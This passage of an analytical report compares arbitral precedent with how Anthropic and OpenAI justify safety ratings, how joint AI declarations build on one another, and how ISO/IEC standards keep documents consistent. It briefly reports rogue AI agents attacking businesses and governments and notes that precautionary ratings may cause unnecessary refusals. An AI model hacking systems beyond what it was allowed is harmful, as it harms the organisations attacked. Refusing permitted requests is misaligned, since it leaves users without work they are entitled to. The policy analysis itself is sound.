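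In *Arbitral Precedent*, Kaufmann-Kohler (2007) asked whether such precedent is a "dream, necessity or excuse". The Argentine cases show why all three words are plausible. Precedent could be called a necessity because investors and governments need to know what a treaty means, a dream because frequent citation did not give them one answer, and an excuse because a tribunal can cite an earlier award instead of thinking the question through. Investment tribunals have nothing quite like WIPO's overview, and they decide far fewer cases with much more at stake in each. Those differences may explain the contrast between the two systems, although two private systems are too few to prove it.

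### Four decisions about AI models

Anthropic and OpenAI have explained several of their decisions in detail. The main documents are Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) and 1 September 2026 announcement about the model it released as GPT-6 Astra. A system card is a company's report on a model's tests and safeguards, published when the company releases the model.

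| Model and date | Decision | Main reason | Earlier decisions mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards. | The model did clearly better than its predecessor on weapons-related tests, so Anthropic "could not rule out the need". | Anthropic's own, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry. | OpenAI had no "definitive evidence", but small gains were adding up. | OpenAI's own view of its previous models |
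| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | OpenAI treated it as High in cybersecurity. | The model passed every warning threshold, so OpenAI could not rule out the High level. | OpenAI's own, on GPT-5.2-Codex and other models |
| Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI designated it Critical in cybersecurity. | The model built working attacks on well-protected software. | OpenAI's own, from August and February 2026 |

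Neither company mentions another developer's decision when explaining these ratings. But each compares its new model with its own earlier ones, much as a court compares a new case with an old one.

Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under weaker protections because it judged the model to be far enough below the relevant threshold, but it warned that later models might soon reach that threshold. Claude Opus 4 then scored clearly higher, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic did not apply ASL-3 to Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, because that model had improved more modestly. The safeguards for Opus 4 included automatic filters on dangerous biological requests and, according to Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 security controls.

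OpenAI's evidence on ChatGPT agent was mixed. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, gave the model ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. The model answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. But it did no better than earlier models on a test of virology troubleshooting, and seven invited experts thought that inexperienced users would still need practical laboratory skills. OpenAI reasoned that its previous models were already "on the cusp" of the High level, and that several increases could together bring a model to that level even if each looked minor.

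This argument addresses a weakness in comparing each model only with the one before it. It also means that the decision depended on how close OpenAI thought the earlier models were to the threshold, and OpenAI had no definitive evidence that those models or the new one had reached it.

OpenAI came closest to distinguishing cases as a lawyer would when it assessed GPT-5.3-Codex. It used three tests, each for a skill it had found in past cyberattacks that did severe harm: finding flaws that attackers could really use, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one test. GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, had not been consistent enough. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, but its success rate on the consistency test was 90%, against 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI itself called those results comparable. Readers can see where OpenAI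 drew the line and question whether so small a difference should matter.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote publicly that the model was the first that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, as Fortune (2026) reported. In the system card, OpenAI said only that it could not be certain the model had these capabilities. Anyone who wanted to follow the decision would need to know whether it was a finding about the model or a precaution.

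Astra is the only one of the four models that OpenAI claimed to have positive proof against a threshold for. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out the Critical level. By 1 September, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. It had also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. It said its safeguards began with the February launch of its first High model and that it had strengthened them since.

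### When a danger "cannot be ruled out"

In May 2025 Anthropic treated a model as if it were above a threshold because tests couldn't show that it was below, and OpenAI did the same two months later. This could be the beginning of a shared principle. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence and recommended the approach to other developers. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote on X that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

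The two companies used the same phrase under different rules. Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger protections unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, so doubt was enough to trigger the rule, even though Anthropic described its decision as precautionary. OpenAI defined its High level by what a model could do, and chose to act before it was sure that the model could do it. A company that followed Anthropic's decision would be applying a rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer, while one that followed OpenAI's would be copying a choice that OpenAI could make differently next time.

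No set of tests can completely rule out a dangerous capability, so the principle would cover every model if companies took it literally. In practice, each company needs some evidence before it takes that possibility seriously. Anthropic relied on a jump in scores over the previous model. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI relied on accumulated small gains, and for GPT-5.3-Codex it relied on thresholds it had set for three tests. Only the thresholds give another company a fairly definite standard to apply, and OpenAI warned that passing all three tests was necessary but not sufficient for the High level.

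Acting on doubt is also more disruptive at higher levels. At the High level, OpenAI could add safeguards and release the model. At the Critical level, its framework requires a halt to development, yet in August OpenAI paused only some of its work on Astra. The partial pause may have been reasonable on preliminary evidence, but it means that OpenAI applied only some of the Critical requirements when it could not rule out that level, after applying the High requirements in full on the same basis in February. When OpenAI cited its biology work of June 2025, it did not explain how much of the rule should apply at a given degree of doubt.

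A precaution can also become routine. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it rated the model High in biology "similarly to ChatGPT agent" and repeated almost word for word that it had no definitive evidence. It then gave GPT-5-Codex the same rating "like GPT-5", and in February 2026 it justified the biology rating of GPT-5.3-Codex by pointing to the other models in the series. OpenAI kept testing these models, so it was not copying the rating blindly, but a rating that began as a precaution had become the default within seven months. If it was too strict, users of every later model had requests refused unnecessarily. Anthropic guarded against this in May 2025 by saying that it might remove the ASL-3 protections if further tests showed that Claude Opus 4 did not need them.

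### OpenAI's pledge to match Anthropic

The clearest case of one company following another involves a promise rather than a model's rating. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and for global cooperation. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed with the call to pace the frontier and pledged that OpenAI would match this commitment. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right".

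Unlike the four ratings, Altman's pledge has one feature of precedent, which is that he openly treated another company's choice as a reason for his own. The motives that lead arbitrators to follow one another could all have influenced him. Anthropic had already done the work of proposing a measure, its proposal gave the industry something specific to agree on, and OpenAI might have looked less careful than its rival if it had declined.

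OpenAI's decision to match Anthropic's commitment is better described as imitation than as following a precedent. A precedent applies a rule to particular facts, so that a later decider can ask whether new facts are similar. Anthropic announced a general practice without deciding a particular case, and OpenAI adopted that practice. The word "match" also leaves open whether, if Anthropic later narrowed its evaluators' access, OpenAI could do the same or would have to keep to the commitment as it stood in September. Standards drafters avoid this problem by stating whether a reference is dated or undated.

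Imitation can still make precedent possible. Once both companies have outside evaluators, both are likely to face the same questions, such as whether an evaluator may see a model before its training ends or publish a disagreement with the company. If Anthropic settled a dispute over one of these questions and published its reasons, an evaluator at OpenAI could cite the decision.

### Which conditions AI decisions meet

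AI companies expect to make the same kind of decision again. OpenAI alone assessed ChatGPT agent, GPT-5, GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra in little more than a year. When it found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below the High level for cybersecurity, it said it expected models to cross that level soon. The next model in the line, GPT-5.2-Codex, was also below it, so readers could follow how OpenAI applied the same threshold over several releases.

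The companies also publish reasons, often at greater length than a domain-name panel would, but they have to leave some out. Anthropic withheld details of the attacks it was most worried about to avoid encouraging anyone to attempt them. This is a good reason for secrecy, but without those details another company can't fully check whether its own model poses the same danger. Other omissions are harder to justify. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique of OpenAI's release, criticized the company for not saying whether it had put its High security controls in place. It added that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

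Similar cases are rarer than the companies' shared vocabulary suggests. Companies word their thresholds differently, and even one company's tests change quickly. In July 2025 OpenAI replaced its set of hacking challenges with a harder one on which models scored roughly 30–50% lower. It reran o3 and o4-mini on the new set so that readers could compare them with ChatGPT agent. Such retesting keeps old decisions usable, but nobody does it routinely across companies. Shared testers may help a little, since Anthropic consulted people from SecureBio about biological threats and OpenAI had SecureBio test ChatGPT agent. An outside organisation that sees several companies' models can notice inconsistent treatment even if the companies never cite one another.

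Anyone can read the decisions, but they are scattered over company websites, system cards and blog posts. No official index lets a reader look up every rating a company justified by saying that it could not rule out a danger. The critique's writer runs a website that analyses AI companies' safety claims. This helps, but one person's reference work doesn't have the standing that WIPO's overview has with the panels whose decisions it summarises.

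Precedent requires consequences for departing from an earlier decision without explanation, and this is the condition that AI companies' frameworks meet least well. Domain-name panellists and arbitrators depend on others to appoint them, and each case has two opposing parties who search the record for decisions that help them. If a panel ignores a relevant decision, the losing side will notice. AI companies rate their own models, and nobody argues the other side before they decide. OpenAI did not discuss Claude Opus 4 when it rated ChatGPT agent, and no one was in a position to make it respond. Critics can complain afterwards, and legislation or negligence claims may eventually make it riskier to ignore what other developers did. Embedded evaluators could do so sooner if the companies let them cite other developers' decisions and promised to answer in writing.

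## Do joint declarations build on one another, and are they kept?

AI developers rarely cite one another's decisions, but many have signed the same joint declarations, in which several companies or governments publicly promise similar conduct. These declarations could make voluntary norms more consistent if each built on the last and signatories kept their promises. Since 2023, drafters have built on earlier texts more often than they have cited them, and companies have kept some promises much better than others.

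### Six declarations since 2023

The table includes the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD issued principles on AI in 2019.

| Declaration | Date | Signatories | Main duties | Link to earlier declarations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 21 July 2023 | Seven companies at first, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024 | Test models before release, protect unreleased model weights, help users recognise AI-made audio and images, report capabilities and limits | None |
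| Hiroshima code of conduct | 30 October 2023 | The G7 governments; no companies | Eleven actions for any developer of advanced AI, including testing, incident reporting and security | Builds on the OECD principles |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies, later twenty | Publish a safety framework by February 2025, set thresholds, and hold a model back if safeguards cannot keep its risk below them | Repeats the White House list of practices without naming it |
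| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee | News reports mention none |
| Paris Call for AI safety and security | 9 November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies, by the Dutch government's list | Disclose capabilities and known risks, support independent evaluation where appropriate, be able to shut models down, share warnings | Names the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments |
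| Dumfries House Principles | 4 December 2026 | No published list; participants came from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and elsewhere | Ten general principles, such as prudence at the frontier and human accountability | The organiser's announcement names none of the other five |

Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) has the clearest references to earlier work. Its signatories credit the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments with laying the groundwork for cooperation. They also mention a G7 meeting at Évian and a United Nations Security Council meeting on AI. They mention neither White House text, although Anthropic and OpenAI had signed the Accord less than six weeks earlier.

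These references don't make any Seoul duty part of the Paris Call, so a company that had ignored its Seoul promises could sign in Paris without agreeing to fulfil them. At Seoul, each company promised to write its own framework. In Paris, governments, researchers and developers went further and committed to "a common framework for the evaluation and risk management of frontier models", building on existing ones. A common framework could reduce the differences between company thresholds, but the signatories set no date for producing it, and Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk.

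The Seoul commitments, by contrast, reuse the White House commitments of 2023 without crediting them. Besides committing to frameworks, the companies affirmed a list of current best practices, such as protecting unreleased model weights and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The list matches the eight White House commitments almost item by item, which is the closest textual connection in the table.

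The two White House texts also overlap. In 2023 the companies promised to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and in 2026 the signatories of the Accord promised to monitor for similar dangers. The Accord goes further on oversight, because its signatories also promised to have an internal team and an outsider check whether their controls work. But it is narrower than the 2023 list, because the four layers of control described in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) do not include labels for AI-made content or research on social harms.

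Its promise that the companies will meet to "establish standards and best practices" repeats one from 2023, when the signatories promised to create or join a forum for that purpose. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum five days after signing. Because this work began three years before the new promise, the promise is hard to count as progress unless the new meetings produce something that the Forum has not.

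The signatories change from one declaration to the next. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all four texts that had corporate signatories. Google and Meta signed both White House texts and the Seoul commitments, but BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reported that they stayed out of the Paris Call, as did the American and Chinese governments. Microsoft signed the Paris Call but not the Accord. The Accord and the Paris Call, issued only weeks apart, therefore cover different parts of the industry.

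Even the list of signatories can be hard to establish. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the Dutch government's copy of the Paris Call, lists nine governments and nine companies, while Stanciuc counted six governments and ten companies. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom appear only on the Dutch list, and the developer Sakana AI only on Stanciuc's. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the declaration was open to new signatories, so the lists may date from different times.

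The Dumfries House Principles have no list of signatories to check. King Charles III brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that promotes ties between the United States and Europe, then ran confidential discussions. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names companies whose staff took part but does not identify any as signatories. LBC's *King warns 'little time to lose' to protect humanity from AI threats* describes leading technology firms as having agreed to the principles. If a company that took part later disliked a principle, it could fairly say that it had never signed it.

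### From Seoul to the company frameworks

The Seoul commitments are the best example of declarations building on one another, because they show one practice moving from a proposal to an industry promise and then into law. METR made the proposal in 2023. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published frameworks, the last of them four days before the Seoul commitments, so the drafters at Seoul had three working examples.

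The Seoul signatories promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Ten months later, METR's comparison included frameworks from twelve of the eventual twenty signatories. Two others had published only a summary or a framework of limited scope, and the remaining six had published nothing that METR could count.

The promise probably caused some of these publications. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks before the Seoul summit, but the other nine on METR's list came afterwards. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in early February 2025, just before the Paris summit. Without a deadline, companies with such different products would have had little reason to publish at the same time.

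Besides publishing a document, the signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below them. Only the six frameworks with all nine of METR's elements combine capability thresholds with conditions for halting both deployment and development. On a strict reading that requires both conditions, six of the twenty signatories had put the central promise in writing by December 2025. Because the commitment says "develop or deploy", a more lenient reader could accept either condition and also count Amazon, Magic and xAI.

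Missing the deadline did not exclude a company from the next declaration. Mistral AI had no framework on METR's list in December 2025, but in November 2026 it signed the Paris Call, whose signatories praise the Seoul commitments as groundwork. Mistral may have good practices that it has not published as a framework, or may have written one since, but the organisers evidently did not require signatories to have an up-to-date record.

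In September 2025 California went further than the companies' promise and made the practice a legal duty for large developers through Senate Bill 53. The common framework promised in the Paris Call would be another step, towards making the companies' frameworks consistent with one another.

### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked the 2023 commitments in more detail in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into a rubric and scored all sixteen signatories on it, giving credit only for conduct the companies had publicly disclosed.

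The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. The companies that signed first, in July 2023, scored higher on average than those that joined later. This could mean that companies joined with less commitment once signing was routine and the first publicity had passed. But the first seven included most of the leading developers of general-purpose models, while the later ones included Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce, which had less reason to publish tests for biological weapons or protect a frontier model's weights. The gap alone doesn't show whether the later companies were less committed or the promises fit their businesses poorly.

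Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, so the other five must have averaged a little over half the available marks. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that met their criteria. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company with that score has done nothing or is keeping its defences secret to guard against theft.

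For a similar reason, 53% does not mean that companies kept about half of their promises. A company loses marks if it does careful work in private, and may gain them if it publishes a thorough account of superficial tests. The score is most reliable for promises to publish something, such as a model's limitations, and least reliable for work that a company has good reason to hide.

It is also hard to tell from public evidence whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour. OpenAI already tested models with outsiders and published the results before July 2023, so some of its high score may reflect habits it would have kept anyway. To measure the effect of the commitments, researchers would need to compare each company before and after it signed, ideally alongside similar companies that never signed. A single round of scoring cannot provide that comparison, but it gives later researchers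 a baseline.

### Checking the newer promises

The Accord's signatories have arranged for more checking than the 2023 signatories did, but not necessarily for more public evidence. Each company's external evaluator and internal teams report to a committee of the company's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. Two companies could each receive a favourable assessment after different tests, and outsiders would not know unless the companies published the assessments.

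Some of the Accord's duties also largely match what signatories were already doing. OpenAI had a board committee overseeing its framework, and Anthropic had an outside reviewer of its main procedures. Signing may have required only modest changes from these companies, but it could matter more for a signatory that had neither arrangement.

The Paris signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. This would help outsiders more than almost anything in the earlier declarations, because they could compare models without first translating each company's terms. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* suggests that it could help people make sense of companies' often cryptic warnings about their own models. The benefit would depend heavily on who decides which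 findings are sensitive. Developers agreed to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", a phrase a company could cite when refusing an evaluator.

Accidents are another source of evidence. The Accord's signatories promised to ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways, and BetaKit notes that rogue AI agents have attacked businesses and governments, sometimes successfully. If a signatory's agent did so again, the public would learn that a control had failed, but they would need an investigation to learn whether the company had lacked robust controls or had been unlucky. A long period without incidents would not prove that the controls worked.

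### The crying-wolf argument

The philosopher Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect in the International Governance of AI*, argues that such declarations lose force when institutions keep issuing them without following through. He compares this to monetary inflation. When a central bank issues more currency but the economy produces no more goods, each note buys less. Similarly, each declaration has less influence on what people expect and do when institutions issue more of them without more enforcement. This can happen even if no institution wants it, because each can gain attention by issuing its own declaration.

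In Aesop's fable, the villagers stop coming because there was never a wolf. In Floridi's version, the danger is real every time, but people stop responding because they have learned that nobody will act on the warning. He cites research on disaster warnings in which people paid less attention after repeated alarms without consequences.

Floridi describes three ways credibility erodes. Audiences tire of hearing that every summit is historic. When powerful companies visibly carry on as before, people start to see governance as a performance, and their doubts can spread to other institutions. Companies face no new penalties, so they have good reason to sign and then change as little as possible. Meanwhile, the wider public may take the activity as a sign that somebody is in control, which weakens demand for actual rules.

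But Floridi does not reject all soft law. He calls it iterative when it advances towards binding rules through successive versions, and substitutive when it takes the place of enforcement and becomes an end in itself. The European Union's data protection law, for example, followed decades of non-binding frameworks that influenced its content. He offers four signs that drafters can look for before they know how things will turn out: 

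- an expiry date or a review mechanism;
- an explicit plan for a binding instrument, with a timetable;
- specific duties for identifiable actors;
- some monitoring or reporting.

He thinks a text with none of these four is almost certainly substitutive. Even a text with all four may fail if politicians lose interest.

Some of the record fits his account well. Six companies missed the Seoul deadline by at least ten months, and one of them signed the next international declaration. In 2026, companies promised to begin discussing standards that they had promised in 2023. The language has also become inflated. According to ABC Color, the French presidency described the Paris Call as the first declaration to bring together company commitments for a coordinated international response to the risks of the most advanced models. But the Call itself credits the Seoul commitments, in which sixteen companies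 from several countries made promises about much the same risks two years earlier.

Google and Meta's refusal to sign the Paris Call fits less well with Floridi's argument that companies join because taking part has no downside and refusing risks their reputation. They may have thought its promises would burden them, or preferred to follow the American government, which did not sign either. Floridi's evidence for declining influence is also mostly by analogy with disaster warnings and the technology industry's earlier attempts at self-regulation. Nobody has measured whether AI companies took the Paris Call less seriously than they took Seoul.

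### Do voluntary texts prepare the way for law?

Pasqua takes a more hopeful view, comparing early voluntary texts to a laboratory that gives legislators something tested to work with. Floridi accepts that this happened with European data protection. He also treats the OECD principles as a partial exception among AI texts, because the OECD reviews how countries apply them and European legislators drew on them for the AI Act. He says that evidence that successive declarations made binding agreements more likely would prove him wrong.

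None of the six declarations has all four of his signs, because none comes with a timetable for binding rules. But several groups of signatories expected law to follow. The companies in 2023 said they intended their commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The G7 governments presented their code as one for developers to follow while governments worked out more lasting rules. The Accord's signatories were more tentative, agreeing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

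The texts do better on duties and reporting. The Seoul commitments gave named companies a document to publish by a given date, so METR could count the results. The Hiroshima code named no companies, but in February 2025 the OECD launched a voluntary system through which developers report on how they apply it. This gives the code some of the institutional support that Floridi credits for the success of the OECD principles. The Paris Call assigns separate duties to developers and policymakers, but has no deadline or review date. The Dumfries House Principles contain the least on duties and reporting. The Ditchley Foundation offers them as a way to judge future choices and states that they are not meant "to prescribe a regulatory system".

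Floridi classifies Seoul as substitutive because the ministers' statement there was non-binding and gave no regulator any responsibility. That is too harsh a judgment of the companies' separate commitments. They lacked the timetable for legislation that Floridi considers necessary for a text to be iterative, but sixteen months later California made their central duty legally binding for large developers. The legislators could have copied the three frameworks that existed before Seoul, but Seoul helped spread the practice from three companies to twelve, and a legal duty is easier to defend when most of the affected companies have already accepted it in public.

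California's law is still weak evidence against his wider argument about international governance, because a single American state cannot bind developers in China and no international treaty has followed from any of the six declarations. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents of the Paris Call but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The Seoul record partly supports Martin-Bariteau. A deadline and METR's unofficial count got most companies to publish something, but the remaining six did not.

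The next international test is the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, where Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) reports that, under the Dumfries House Principles, absolute limits on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems will require an international agreement. If governments wrote those limits into a binding text at the summit, they would have built on even the vaguest declaration in the table.

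## How do standards bodies keep their documents consistent, and does that reach frontier AI?

The Paris Call credits the Seoul commitments without committing its signatories to any of the duties in them. A reference in a technical standard can carry requirements, and ISO and IEC have rules on which references do so, which edition of a cited document applies, and which documents may not contradict one another. These rules help keep a large body of texts consistent even though many committees write them. They have had much less effect on frontier AI, because companies write their safety frameworks outside the ISO and IEC system and the technology changes faster than the committees can work.

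### How a committee writes a standard

A standard begins as a proposal, which national standards bodies vote on. If they accept it, a committee assigns the drafting to a working group of experts, following the procedures in *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026). National bodies and partner organisations appoint the experts, but most act in a personal capacity, and the group's convenor must set aside any national position. The group works by consensus, which for ISO means no sustained opposition on important points, not unanimity. Its draft goes to the parent committee for comment and then to a ballot in which each country has one vote.

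Committees in related fields must also exchange proposals and working drafts. If one committee asks for this arrangement, called a liaison, the other has to accept. Liaison representatives can attend meetings and comment, but they can't vote. A committee on medical devices can therefore find out that the AI committee plans to define a word differently, and object before either publishes. If two committees want to write about the same subject, they can set up a joint working group, and both must reach consensus on its final committee draft.

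ISO and IEC also publish documents with less authority than a full standard. Their drafting rules, *Directives, Part 2* (ISO/IEC, 2021), describe a Technical Specification as a document for subjects that are still developing or on which experts have not reached consensus. Two Technical Specifications on the same subject may compete, but neither may conflict with an existing International Standard. AI companies have no such rule, so Google can publish a threshold that contradicts OpenAI's without either company having to resolve the conflict.

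ISO also reviews its standards every five years, while IEC's review intervals range from three to twelve years, according to Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*. At each review, the committee can confirm, revise or withdraw the standard. Five years is a sensible interval for many industrial products but may be too long for frontier AI. Anthropic, for example, issued nine versions of its safety policy in less than three years.

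### A shared vocabulary, and two meanings of "risk"

A committee writing about AI can cite ISO/IEC 22989 instead of defining every term itself. That standard, published in 2022, defines basic AI concepts, including bias and fairness. Roberts and Ziosi report in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that ISO and IEC are updating it to include terms for advanced AI. If several standards cite the same vocabulary, an auditor can use the same definitions when checking a company against all of them.

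The system still defines some important words in more than one way. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, defines it as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. The difference could matter to a developer deciding whether to release a model that might help an attacker. Losing customers to a rival because of a delay would be a risk under ISO 31000, since it affects the company's objectives, but only the harm from an attack would count under the medical definition. ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on managing AI risk, applies ISO 31000.

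AI companies also use some terms from standards differently. In risk management standards, "risk evaluation" is the step where an organisation compares the results of its analysis with criteria it has already set. At an AI company, an "evaluation" usually means a test of a model, which belongs to the earlier step of analysis. An auditor and a developer could therefore agree that the evaluation was complete while referring to different stages.

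### What happens when a cited standard changes

Drafters have to choose between a dated and an undated normative reference before they know what the next edition of the cited document will contain.

Suppose a committee publishes a standard in 2027 for testing whether AI models help people make dangerous substances. Developers must measure how often novices succeed with the model's help, and must strengthen their safeguards if more than 25% do. The standard takes its definition of "novice" from a separate vocabulary, whose 2026 edition defines a novice as someone with no scientific training after school. In 2029 another committee revises the vocabulary to define a novice as someone whose training ended with an undergraduate science degree. A developer tests its model on both groups, and 15% of the untrained people succeed, compared with 35% of the graduates.

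| | Dated reference to the 2026 edition | Undated reference |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a novice in 2030 | Someone with no scientific training after school | Someone with an undergraduate science degree |
| Result for this model | 15%, so no stronger safeguards | 35%, so stronger safeguards |
| What the reference protects | The meaning that the testing committee agreed to, and comparison with earlier results | Agreement with other standards that use the new edition |
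| What it risks | Reliance on a definition that experts have abandoned | A change in the requirement that the testing committee never approved |

The committee chose 25% with untrained people in mind, and the dated reference preserves that meaning of "novice". But other standards that cite the new edition now use the word differently, and the difference could last until the testing standard is reviewed, perhaps in 2032. The undated reference keeps the definition consistent across these standards, but it lets the testing standard's meaning change whenever the definition does. A model that passed in 2028 could fail in 2030 even though neither the model nor the text of the testing standard had changed.

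Liaison makes undated references safer, because the testing committee would see the draft vocabulary and could adjust its threshold in time. A standard that cited a company's safety framework would lack this protection. The company could change the standard's requirements by revising the framework if the reference were undated, while a dated reference could leave the standard several versions behind the framework before the standard's first review.

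### The certificate and the people who check the certifier

The frontier companies' clearest connection to this system is ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. It requires an organisation to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold certificates, according to a commentary from CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations.

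ISO leaves audits to private certifiers, which companies hire to check their AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. The certifiers must meet a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, written for those who audit and certify such systems. An accreditation body then checks whether the certifier is competent, so a customer who has never met the auditor can have some confidence in the audit. In January 2026 the United Kingdom's accreditation service accredited the British Standards Institution, the first certifier under its scheme for ISO/IEC 42001.

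ISO and IEC published the management standard in December 2023 but did not publish the standard for its auditors until 2025. The auditors who issued the earliest certificates could follow only general rules for auditing management systems, so those certificates may be less comparable with one another than later ones.

A certificate shows that an outsider examined a company's process and found that it met the standard. CEPA points out that this does not guarantee that ChatGPT gives accurate answers, that nobody can misuse Claude or that Gemini is unbiased. Two certified companies may also respond differently to the same danger. OpenAI and Anthropic can both hold certificates despite their different rules on cyberattacks, because the standard requires companies to assess risks but does not set a limit on acceptable risk.

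A customer also has to check what the certificate covers. AWS, Google and Microsoft obtained theirs for parts of their AI operations, and a customer may learn little from a cloud service's certificate about the team that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

Certifying each model instead would provide more useful information, but standards experts told Roberts and Ziosi that large language models change constantly, so a certificate for one might lose its value shortly after an auditor issued it. Some thought certifying the organisation might be preferable. A management certificate lasts longer because it doesn't depend on the details of any one model.

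### European standards and the presumption of conformity

A voluntary standard can have strong legal effects. Under European Union product law, the European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, to write standards that explain how to meet a law's requirements. Once the Commission formally recognises such a standard, it is known as a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity. Authorities must treat that company as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. Companies may comply in other ways, but they must show that their approach meets the law's requirements.

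CEN and CENELEC can adopt an ISO or IEC text as a European standard instead of writing their own. Their national members must then publish it as a national standard and withdraw any that conflict with it, so one international text can replace dozens of national ones. World trade rules also encourage countries to base technical regulations on international standards, though a country may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate policy goal.

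Roberts and Ziosi report that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC will adopt some ISO/IEC standards directly for the EU AI Act, but that in other areas experts judged the international texts inadequate for the Act.

The two sets of standards have different purposes. ISO/IEC 42001 helps any organisation manage AI in general, while the Act imposes specific duties on companies that provide high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, as the medical standard does, and aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could carefully follow guidance based on its own objectives and still fail to collect evidence about the applicants its software rejects. In this case, the European standard may need to diverge from the international text to serve the Act's purpose.

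The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, but CEN and CENELEC published the first one in July 2026. It covers how providers of high-risk systems organise and document their quality controls. According to CEPA's commentary, written after publication, the Commission had not yet formally recognised the standard. Without that recognition, the standard gives no presumption of conformity. The European Union has also postponed some of the most demanding duties for high-risk systems until 2027 and 2028.

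CEPA thinks companies will probably adopt both standards, the international one as a credential that customers recognise worldwide and the European one for its legal effect. Large companies can handle the duplicated work, but small vendors may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors.

Even a recognised standard on high-risk systems would do little to align the companies' thresholds for catastrophic risk. It would cover uses such as recruitment, whereas the companies' frameworks mainly address what a model could enable, before anyone has chosen a use for it. The European Union currently relies on a separate Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

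### Company frameworks beside risk management standards

Ziosi and colleagues compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and several related standards. Both kinds of document assign responsibility, set criteria for what counts as too much risk, analyse the danger, choose safeguards and provide for updates. They differ mainly in how they do these things.

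| | Risk management standards | Company frameworks |
|---|---|---|
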